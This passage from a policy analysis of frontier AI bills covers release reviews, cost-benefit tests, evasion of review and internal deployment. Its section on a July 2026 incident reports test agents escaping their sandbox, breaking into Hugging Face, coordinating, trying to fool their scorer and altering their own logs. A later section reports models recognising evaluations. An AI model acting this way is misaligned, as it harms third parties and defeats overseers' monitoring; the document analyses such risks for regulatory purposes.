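| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's October draft) | – | Registered evaluators | Periodic | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge | – | – |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Training above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Before release | Participation; no pass mark | Nobody, if the developer takes part | At least $1 million a day | Testing programme within 90 days |

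### What opponents say

The White House has been sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). One reason is delay. In the worst case, the NSA bill would delay our company's release by two months, while OpenAI waited only twelve days to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. The actual delay could be shorter, because a company can hand over a nearly finished model while it completes its own tests. But then the NSA might approve a version that differs from the one customers get.

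Supporters of the bills reply that controls make faster progress possible. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, although the analogy leaves open how strict the controls should be. Maloy makes a more modest case in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, saying companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use. The deadline in Gottheimer's bill is a more concrete concession, since it stops a slow agency from holding a model indefinitely.

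The events of 2026 made it harder to answer the objection that review could be misused for political ends. Most of these bills rely on the Commerce Department, which issued the unexplained order against Fable. The White House has since asked the department's AI testers to report informally to one of its own offices. The July FRONTIER text would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint that person and could overrule their advice. The Under Secretary would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. An administration that wanted to punish one company or spare another could put pressure on every official and contractor involved.

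The sponsors rely on procedure to limit abuse of emergency powers. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as "targeted", for serious and immediate dangers, and her office promises due process. FRONTIER provides for written findings, notices to Congress and eventual court review. These safeguards would make abuse more visible, and probably rarer. But a court would consider only whether a final order was arbitrary or unlawful, and judges applying that test tend to defer to the government on technical questions.

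Critics who want stronger regulation worry more about the thresholds. Under the July FRONTIER text, officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Counting only the harm from a single incident also leaves out harm that builds up slowly. A model that helped criminals steal $500 million in each of ten separate attacks would fall below the harm threshold.

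Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, defends the thresholds as sparing smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". That answers people who fear the bill covers too much, but not those who think it covers too little. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, still called the bill a "positive step" because it treats frontier AI as needing dedicated oversight (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026).

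The fight over state law did the most damage to the early proposals. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in just three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. But those areas cover most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws do, and the ban had no end date.

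Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the bill, wanted uniform standards instead of fifty different sets of state rules. That argument was stronger before New York rewrote its law to match California's. The July text would have barred states from writing stricter rules, but it let their attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties. A state could therefore have enforced the federal rules even if the Justice Department didn't want to. By December the main bills no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Jacobs was calling hers "a floor – not a ceiling".

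### What the new majorities change

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills it hasn't passed by then will die. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The American AI Security Act is before the same committee and the Intelligence Committee. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been waiting in the Senate since 2025, and Schiff introduced his a month before the end of the Congress. The SAFE and AEGIS acts are still drafts. Sponsors can reintroduce bills that die, but they will have to start from the beginning in the new Congress.

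Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will chair the committees, so they can schedule hearings that Republicans might have postponed, and they can pass a bill in the House with no Republican votes. They also have an electoral reason to try, since Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

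Democrats still can't make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The bills therefore need Republican support. The SAFE AI Act and the American AI Security Act have Republican sponsors, but Trahan's revised bill doesn't.

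Democrats also have to agree on who writes the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' authority. Chuck Schumer, the Senate leader, hadn't said whether he wanted a joint committee.

The easiest provisions to pass may be those that require the least of developers before a release. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and third-party audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. A law limited to those measures would give officials a lot of information about our company, but the model would still come out on 1 June.

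## How could the costs and benefits of a release be assessed?

Officials would learn a lot about our company's model from disclosure, but somebody would still have to decide whether the good it does is worth the chance of a disaster. A cost-benefit analysis of the release makes that comparison for one model and everyone it affects. A cost-benefit analysis of the regulation instead compares the good and harm that a rule, such as compulsory NSA testing, does across all the models it covers. The expense of the reviews matters less, but who pays for them can affect how far anyone should trust the results.

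No enacted law requires a cost-benefit analysis of a release. The EU's AI Act and the laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with serious risks and what developers do about them, without requiring anyone to weigh those risks against the model's benefits. Tam, in *United States*, also lists a Connecticut law, which is narrower and covers internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Among the bills, only the July text of the FRONTIER Act is known to include benefits in the judgment. Under the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, the NSA would look for dangerous abilities, apparently without considering benefits such as the model's usefulness to a hospital.

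Analyses of regulation are much more common. Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their significant rules, so the Commerce Department would probably have to assess the regulations that FRONTIER calls for. Congress has no such duty when it passes the act itself. The order doesn't cover a letter to a single company, so nobody had to estimate what the June shutdown would cost Anthropic's customers. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, but lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later, during negotiations.

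### What FRONTIER counts as safe enough

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. As a formula, the test is B > p × L, where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss if it happens.

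Suppose, with invented figures, that our company's model would bring society $600 million of benefits in its first year that existing models can't provide, and that the catastrophe it might cause would cost $100 billion. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily, but at 1% the expected loss is $1 billion and it fails. The threshold is 0.6%, so a verifier would need to know whether the true probability is above or below that.

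The bill doesn't specify how to estimate p, how to put a price on deaths, or whether the developer's own profit counts as a benefit. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each applicant for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods. Two licensed verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The definition also biases the comparison towards release, because benefits of any size count, while harms count only if a single incident is large enough to meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

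A more serious flaw is that the test compares total benefits with total expected losses. American courts have used a similar-looking formula since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand decided whether a barge owner was negligent for leaving a barge unattended. Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, and judges who follow him usually ask how much of that loss the precaution would have prevented. Suppose our model's benefits are $5 billion and p is 1%, so the expected loss is $1 billion. A $20 million filter would cut p to 0.1% and the expected loss by $900 million. By Hand's reasoning, a company that left out the filter would be negligent. But the model passes under FRONTIER's definition without the filter, so the filter is optional. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of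 care. Courts could apply Hand's comparison under such a duty, depending on its wording.

Supporters and critics of the bill disagree about who would apply the test. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill "leaves AI companies to perform a cost-benefit analysis" on releasing a high-risk model. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for having independent organisations judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), those organisations would use the definition as their benchmark.

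Carson is right about the day of the release, because the verifier doesn't have to report before a launch. If a new model's abilities lead the verifier to conclude that its last favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time. Our company could still launch on 1 June using its own estimates of B and p, then hear in July that the verifier disagrees.

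Failing the test wouldn't by itself take a model off the market, because the Commerce Secretary's emergency power depends on an imminent catastrophic risk and makes no mention of benefits. For the same reason, a model that passed could still be suspended. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's revision adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but no public account covers whether the revision keeps the definition.

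### The cost of a 30-day delay

If the $600 million of benefits arrives evenly over the year, a 30-day delay costs society about $50 million. This assumes that a newer model will replace this one on the same date despite the delay, so the lost month is never made up. If the replacement also comes a month later, most of this model's benefits are only postponed, but people wait longer for the next one.

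To be worth $50 million, a review has to reduce the expected loss by at least that much. If the loss L would be $100 billion, the review must lower its probability p by 0.05 percentage points. If p starts at 1%, that means removing a twentieth of the risk, which seems achievable for a competent team that can demand fixes. If p starts at 0.1%, the review has to remove half. If officials may only observe and can't change anything, the review is unlikely to justify the delay at either level.

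Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The losses from this delay are harder to estimate, since it could postpone every later model as well. In the same proposal, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wrote that there are "great benefits to AI" and that stopping development would be undesirable. He evidently thinks the extra safety is worth the delay, but he would need to estimate the value of both to show it.

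### Why the numbers are weak

The developer holds most of the evidence about benefits. It knows who uses its models and for what, while officials see test results and whatever the company chooses to share. Revenue is a poor measure of benefit. A customer who switches from an almost identical rival and pays $20 a month adds to the company's sales but hardly anything to society's benefit, while another who pays the same might use the model to save a business. A developer that wants to launch has a strong reason to emphasize cases like the second, especially since it collects the revenue while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

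Estimating p is harder still. Even a perfect uplift study measures only how much a model helps someone trying to build a weapon. An evaluator also needs to know how many people will try and how many of them would fail or be caught anyway.

There have been too few releases to show that the risk of a catastrophe is low. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that, judging by the incidents developers have recently disclosed, AI has not yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But if there had been 50 frontier releases without a catastrophe, each with the same unknown risk, that risk could still be almost 6% per release at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a risk of 1% at that level would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000. By then, the early releases would provide very little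 evidence about the new models.

The least understood disasters also tend to dominate the total expected loss. If a release carried a 0.9% chance of a $10 billion cyberattack and a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion pandemic, the cyberattack would add $90 million to the expected loss and the pandemic would add $1 billion. More than nine-tenths of the total would then come from a probability that nobody can measure, and a small change in its estimate can reverse the decision.

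### Should anyone do this sum for a catastrophe?

Legal scholars and economists had this argument long before frontier AI, mostly about climate change and other large hazards. Richard Posner, a federal judge, defended cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). When a disaster's probability is unknown, he suggested dividing what society spends on preventing it by the loss it would cause, which gives the probability that the spending implies. Officials who impose a delay costing $50 million to avoid a $100 billion loss are acting as if the delay lowers the probability of that loss by at least 0.05 percentage points, and critics can ask whether the officials believe it does.

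Cass Sunstein, a law professor, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that "better safe than sorry" gives no guidance when both choices are dangerous. Holding back a model that finds software flaws also leaves hospitals with flaws they could have fixed. But he accepted that a government may sometimes guard against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities.

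The economist Martin Weitzman raised the most damaging technical objection to cost-benefit analysis in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. Suppose that each time disasters get ten times larger, they become only five times less likely. Each step up in size then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total grows without limit unless the analyst sets a maximum size. The answer depends on that maximum, which the data can't determine. The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the expected loss is unlimited only under special assumptions about how slowly the probabilities fall and how much people would pay to avoid the worst outcomes. Nobody knows whether those assumptions hold for AI.

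In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling objected on moral grounds to putting a price on lives. They argued that it hides who is put at risk for whose gain, and that costs to industry get more weight because they are easier to count. Their description fits an AI release, where the developer can document its lost sales precisely but the people who might be harmed don't know who they are.

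These objections count strongly against using B > p × L as a pass mark, since a company could choose a value of p that gives the answer it wants. They apply less to Posner's backward calculation because it doesn't require anyone to know p. A reviewer could tell our company that its release makes sense only if the risk is below 0.6%, then ask for evidence that it is. If the company has only benchmark scores, nobody knows whether the risk is that low.

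### A duty to assess that leaves the decision open

Environmental law offers a way to require an analysis of costs and benefits without binding the agency to its result. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement covers the likely effects and the alternatives, and the public can comment on a draft. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that NEPA prescribes a process but doesn't mandate a result, so an agency that has properly described the environmental damage may still go ahead.

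This duty still changes what agencies do. Opponents can sue over a missing or careless analysis, and a court can make the agency do it properly. An agency can skip the full statement if it finds that a project will have no significant effect. Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, observed in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that agencies often add safeguards to a project until they can make that finding. He also criticised the law for not requiring agencies to check whether their predictions came true.

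NEPA wouldn't cover our company's launch, since the launch needs no federal decision. But a similar law for AI could require the company to publish a statement by 1 May on what the model can do, what could go wrong, and which alternatives it rejected, such as a first month with vetted customers only. Outside researchers could point out what the company had missed, and it would have to answer them. It could still launch on 1 June, but it couldn't later claim that nobody had warned it. FRONTIER's model report is much weaker because it can be published at launch, doesn't have to discuss alternatives and isn't opened to comments. Predictions in the company's statement would also be easier to check afterwards than those for a dam, since developers can keep records of how people use their models.

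A White House council found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, longer than most AI models stay in use. Congress set a general limit of two years in 2023, and agencies can make special arrangements in an emergency. The council also struggled to decide how agencies should assess unlikely disasters. In 1978 it told agencies to analyse the worst case when they lacked information. In 1986 it replaced that rule with one that covered improbable catastrophes only where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, and in 2025 it withdrew its NEPA regulations. An AI law would need a limit like the one in the 1986 rule, or developers could hide plausible dangers among pages of speculation.

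### Who pays for the review?

The review costs very little compared with the delay. Suppose 25 specialists who each cost $300,000 a year spend two months on our company's model. Their time costs $1.25 million, before computing costs. Each day of delay costs society about $1.6 million on the earlier figures, so a second team of the same size would save more than it cost if it shortened the review by one day. CAISI's yearly budget is $10 million, which is about the cost of delaying this one model by six days.

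Fees are one way to pay for more staff. Under a 1992 law, the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies for reviewing their applications, and by 2025 the fee for a full application was more than $4 million. In return, the agency commits to target dates for its reviews. The fee is the same whether or not the agency approves the drug, but an agency that depends on fees may come to treat the companies as its customers.

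Under FRONTIER, the government would charge large developers only enough to cover the cost of registering them, so writing the rules, supervising the verifiers and preparing emergency orders would depend on money from Congress. In contrast, charter fees would fund the whole authority that Representative Jayapal has proposed, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The developer would also hire its own auditor and verifier. FRONTIER forbids tying an auditor's pay to the result, and Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes the same restriction in Anthropic's October draft. FRONTIER leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the client, so a ban on payment by result isn't enough.

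An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and a smokestack is far easier to measure than a frontier model. But a similar system for AI would be simple to set up. Our company would pay its fee to the Commerce Department,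 which would choose the verifier.

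## How can a developer get round a review?

Even a well-chosen verifier can assess only the models and releases that the law covers. A developer can keep a model outside the law's definitions, or go through the review in a way that ensures officials learn very little. Staying outside the definitions is avoidance, which is lawful as long as the company is honest about it. An uninformative review can also be lawful, provided no one misleads the reviewers.

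The July text of the FRONTIER Act has unusually detailed definitions, so it's a good place to look for gaps. It doesn't require developers to wait for anyone before launching a model. But suppose Congress kept the definitions and added a rule giving officials 30 days to test each new or substantially modified frontier model before the developer deploys it. Our company wants to launch on 1 June without giving them that time.

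### Staying under the computing threshold

The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. To avoid review, a developer could stop the main training run at 95% of the threshold and then improve the model with methods that need less computation, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. FRONTIER blocks this by adding later training to the total. If the reinforcement learning took another 10% of the threshold, the model would be at 105% and officials would get their 30 days.

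An efficient model is harder to catch. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

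That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of FRONTIER's. DeepSeek says it then spent about $294,000 on the further training that turned V3 into R1. R1 came out in January 2025 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests. A company could use the same methods to escape a law, though nothing suggests that DeepSeek chose this size for that reason.

Our company could also train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and use its answers to train a much smaller one with 2 × 10^25. It would sell only the small model, and FRONTIER's definition doesn't clearly count the computing power used to train the large one. A recital of the EU's AI Act does better because it counts the computing power spent on generating training data. FRONTIER's definition could also borrow from the bill's rule on emergency orders, which already extends them to later models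 trained largely on a suspended model's outputs.

Officials couldn't correct the threshold themselves, because the July text allows them to raise it but not lower it, even though they must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would let them lower it. Giving officials the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can, would cover a model like R1, but it would also give them more discretion to abuse.

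Neither change would help with the problem De Mooy raises, that important abilities increasingly come from several models working together. Each model could be under the threshold on its own.

### Calling customers evaluators

In the first section's example, Company A sold a "research preview" to forty corporations and argued that they weren't the public. That argument would fail under FRONTIER, which defines deployment as making a model available to any third party. But the definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model", so Company A could rename its preview an evaluation programme and send every customer a monthly feedback form.

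Without the exception, a developer would count as deploying a model whenever it sent a copy to outside testers, including the officials who were supposed to review it. But the word "primary" is hard to apply, because a judge would have to decide what forty corporations mainly wanted the model for. Large previews are already normal, as with Mythos and GPT-5.6. Many of the partners wanted those models for real security work, so their access would probably count as deployment, but a developer could argue otherwise.

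Tighter wording could define an evaluator as someone who doesn't pay for access, doesn't use the model's answers in their own business, and reports their findings to the developer by a fixed date. Genuine evaluation programmes would remain lawful, but a company that invented one to hide ordinary sales would commit a violation by misleading the authorities.

FRONTIER's separate rule for confidential deployments lets a developer delay publishing its report on a model if customers have promised secrecy for security reasons and the developer sends the report to the Under Secretary by the day those customers get access. This makes sense for a hacking tool meant for defenders, but the delay has no time limit, so a model could serve confidential customers for years before the public saw the report. A 90-day limit that officials could renew would prevent that.

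### Changing the model a little at a time

Suppose our company gives officials their 30 days, launches, and then improves the model every month. The new rule would apply again only if the model were new or substantially modified. FRONTIER defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as a new feature. Retraining a chatbot until it's much better at hacking changes the model, but arguably not how the company deploys it. The Under Secretary could settle this question in the detailed criteria, which would be due within 180 days.

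Developers already make important changes to a model without changing its name. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by the following spring. The April 2025 update made the model so eager to please that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The results of its automated tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

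Small changes also add up. If each update makes a model 4% better at some dangerous task, nobody would call any one update significant, but twelve of them make the model 60% better than the version officials tested. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the same problem inside companies, where a model assessed in January and retrained daily through February could be very different by March. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York let each developer write its own criteria for when a change is large enough to disclose.

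In the EU, by contrast, anything the original developer builds on the same large training run is the same model and "never a new model", according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. A company therefore can't shed its duties by renaming an update. But the rule may give developers more time to comply, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and a developer could argue that this deadline also covers a heavily updated version of an old model. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

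A law can deal with gradual change by requiring that each update be compared with the last version officials tested, rather than with the previous release. It could require a new review once the model's score on a private test has risen by a set amount or six months have passed, whichever comes first.

### Using another company or another country

FRONTIER adds up the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates to decide whether the developer is "large". But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another company "through an intermediary". Taken literally, this covers a subsidiary's subsidiary but misses a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A laboratory with little revenue could therefore claim that its giant parent doesn't count. This is probably a drafting mistake. American securities rules avoid it by covering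 control exercised "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries".

A second gap is that the duty to report falls on the company that trained the model. If a company trained a model and passed it to a sister company to sell, it could argue that the sister company wasn't a third party, and the sister company could argue that it had trained nothing. A judge might well reject these arguments, but it would still be safer to place the duty on anyone who deploys a frontier model or lets an affiliate do so. The bill's emergency orders already bind affiliates, and anyone else who knowingly helps to break an order.

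Launching abroad first is lawful in most places, but it wouldn't help our company much under FRONTIER, which covers foreign as well as interstate commerce. It works better against European law. If a developer releases a model only outside the EU and a European firm later builds it into a product, the model then counts as being on the EU market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the original developer is normally responsible, but if it has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the European firm takes on the duties.

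Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images had a similar exclusion, which withheld rights from companies based in the EU. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. An exclusion like this protects Europeans if everyone obeys it, but a small software firm in Munich that ignores it becomes responsible for a model it didn't train and probably can't evaluate. The Commission could require developers to show that they enforce an exclusion before the exclusion relieves them of responsibility.

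### Publishing the weights

Our company could put its model through review as a chatbot with strong filters, then publish the weights a month later. FRONTIER lists "releasing a model weight" as a substantial modification, so the company would need a new report. Our added rule would give officials another 30 days. Under the bill as written, the company could publish that report with the weights, when it would be too late to take them back. A useful rule would require the company to test the model without its safeguards before publishing the weights.

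In 2023 researchers reported that they had undone the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, as much as DeepSeek used to train V3.

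The high limit spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes. Lowering it would do little for safety, because someone who spends $200 on making a model more dangerous is unlikely to report it to EU regulators. A regulator can realistically hold only the original developer to a review, and only before the weights are public. EU law partly reflects this, as it does not exempt open models with systemic risk from the safety duties.

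### Keeping the model inside the company

Internal deployment is the largest gap, because it can keep a company's most capable model out of a release review for months or for good. Our company's engineers want to start using its model on 1 March, three months before the launch. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites an early 2026 estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

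Internal models often have fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper note that companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models change code or start training runs. A developer might even decide never to release its model, in which case a review tied to release would never begin. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect that competition may lead companies to release less and keep their best systems for themselves.

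The Hawley-Blumenthal bill bans developers from deploying a model without taking part in government testing, but it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". The ban therefore doesn't apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody. The Energy Department could demand the code and weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that it would first have to know that the model existed.

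California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. If fifty engineers at a company used its model every day, the company would decide for itself whether that was extensive. The quarterly reports to officials contain summaries without the underlying test results, so a regulator would have trouble challenging that decision.

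It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, because its rules apply to general-purpose models that a company has placed on the market. Pistillo's best argument for coverage relies on a recital which says that once a company puts a system into service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. Pistillo argues that this applies to internal use because, to get real work out of a model, a company builds it into a larger system with tools and access to the company's network.

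Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. The same recital exempts some internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and a company could claim this exemption for its coding assistant. But if the assistant writes the company's next commercial model, it's hard to see how the process could be inessential to a product.

FRONTIER goes further than these laws because its verifiers and emergency orders also cover internal use. Even so, nobody would have to examine our company's model before 1 March.

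A drafter who wants an earlier check has to choose when it starts, since a model can move gradually from experiment to daily use without anyone announcing a deployment. It could start on the first day the model can run code on the company's ordinary network or work on its own successor. This trigger would miss some risky uses, but a broader one would put ordinary research under review, which Kwon and Casper warn could deter useful work.

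The company would also have to give officials useful information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists four subjects: what the model can do, what the company uses it for, how the company limits the risks, and how it governs the model's use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the usual filters to measure their full abilities. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software packages only through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging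 Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials.

OpenAI first said the models were trying to get the test's answers. At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research later studied the agents' records. They found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

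The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

A review before release would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI says that the more capable of the models was a research prototype "never intended for public release", so there would have been no review. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that the government had just cleared for broad launch. Officials testing the customer version would have tested its usual safeguards, but OpenAI had deliberately reduced those for ExploitGym.

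Even a rule on internal deployment might have missed the attack, if a test doesn't count as deployment. Officials also can't insist on knowing a model's hacking ability before anyone tests it, since the test is how they find out. The law would need a separate rule for tests, requiring proper isolation and live monitoring from the first time a model gets tools. OpenAI strengthened both after the attack, but no American law had required it to do so before.

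### Reviews that test very little

A company that can't escape a review can still hand over the model late. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The testing was voluntary, and OpenAI broke no law. A law requiring review could start the 30 days only once the testers confirm they have everything they need.

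A developer can also weaken a review by limiting the verifier's access. FRONTIER would give verifiers access to everything "reasonably necessary", but it would also let the developer impose security rules to protect its trade secrets. It is legitimate to require that the weights stay on the company's own machines, but much less so to limit testers to two hours a day on a slow connection. The bill would require the verifier to describe any serious limits in its report, which would at least stop the company from advertising a poor test as a thorough one, although the launch could still go ahead.

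A developer can also give testers a different model from the one customers get. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The entry was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download came about 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, and no law governed the ranking, but in a compulsory review, secretly submitting a safer version than the one on sale would be a violation.

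Honest developers also change models after testing, often to fix what the testers found. A law can allow for this by requiring the company to submit a hash with the model. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. If the hash of the released weights doesn't match, officials know the weights have changed and can ask how. The submission would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions, because a company can make a model behave very differently without changing its weights.

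A matching hash doesn't help if the model behaves differently during a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that frontier models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people could. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass without the developer intending any deception. The developer would have broken no rule unless it trained the model to do this, or knew about it and didn't disclose it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack altered records of their own actions, so reviewers can't always rely on a model's logs either.

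### How Volkswagen passed its tests

For about six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test. Regulators ran the test in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers, and followed a published pattern of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software checked signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. If these matched a test, the car switched on its full pollution controls. On the road, it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

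The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, exposed this while trying to show that diesel cars could be clean under strict American rules. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A BMW mostly stayed within the emissions limit, but a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times.

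The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen did not admit the truth until September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 models. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had also used software updates to make cars better at recognising a test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs.

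Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, which made this a clear violation. An AI model may learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. The road test would work in both cases. Officials could open ordinary customer accounts under other names, give the released model tasks that look like real work, and compare the results with those from the review. They could do this only after the launch, and only for a model that customers can use, so outsiders could not have tested OpenAI's prototype this way.

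## Why does competition make skipping review attractive, and how large must a penalty be?

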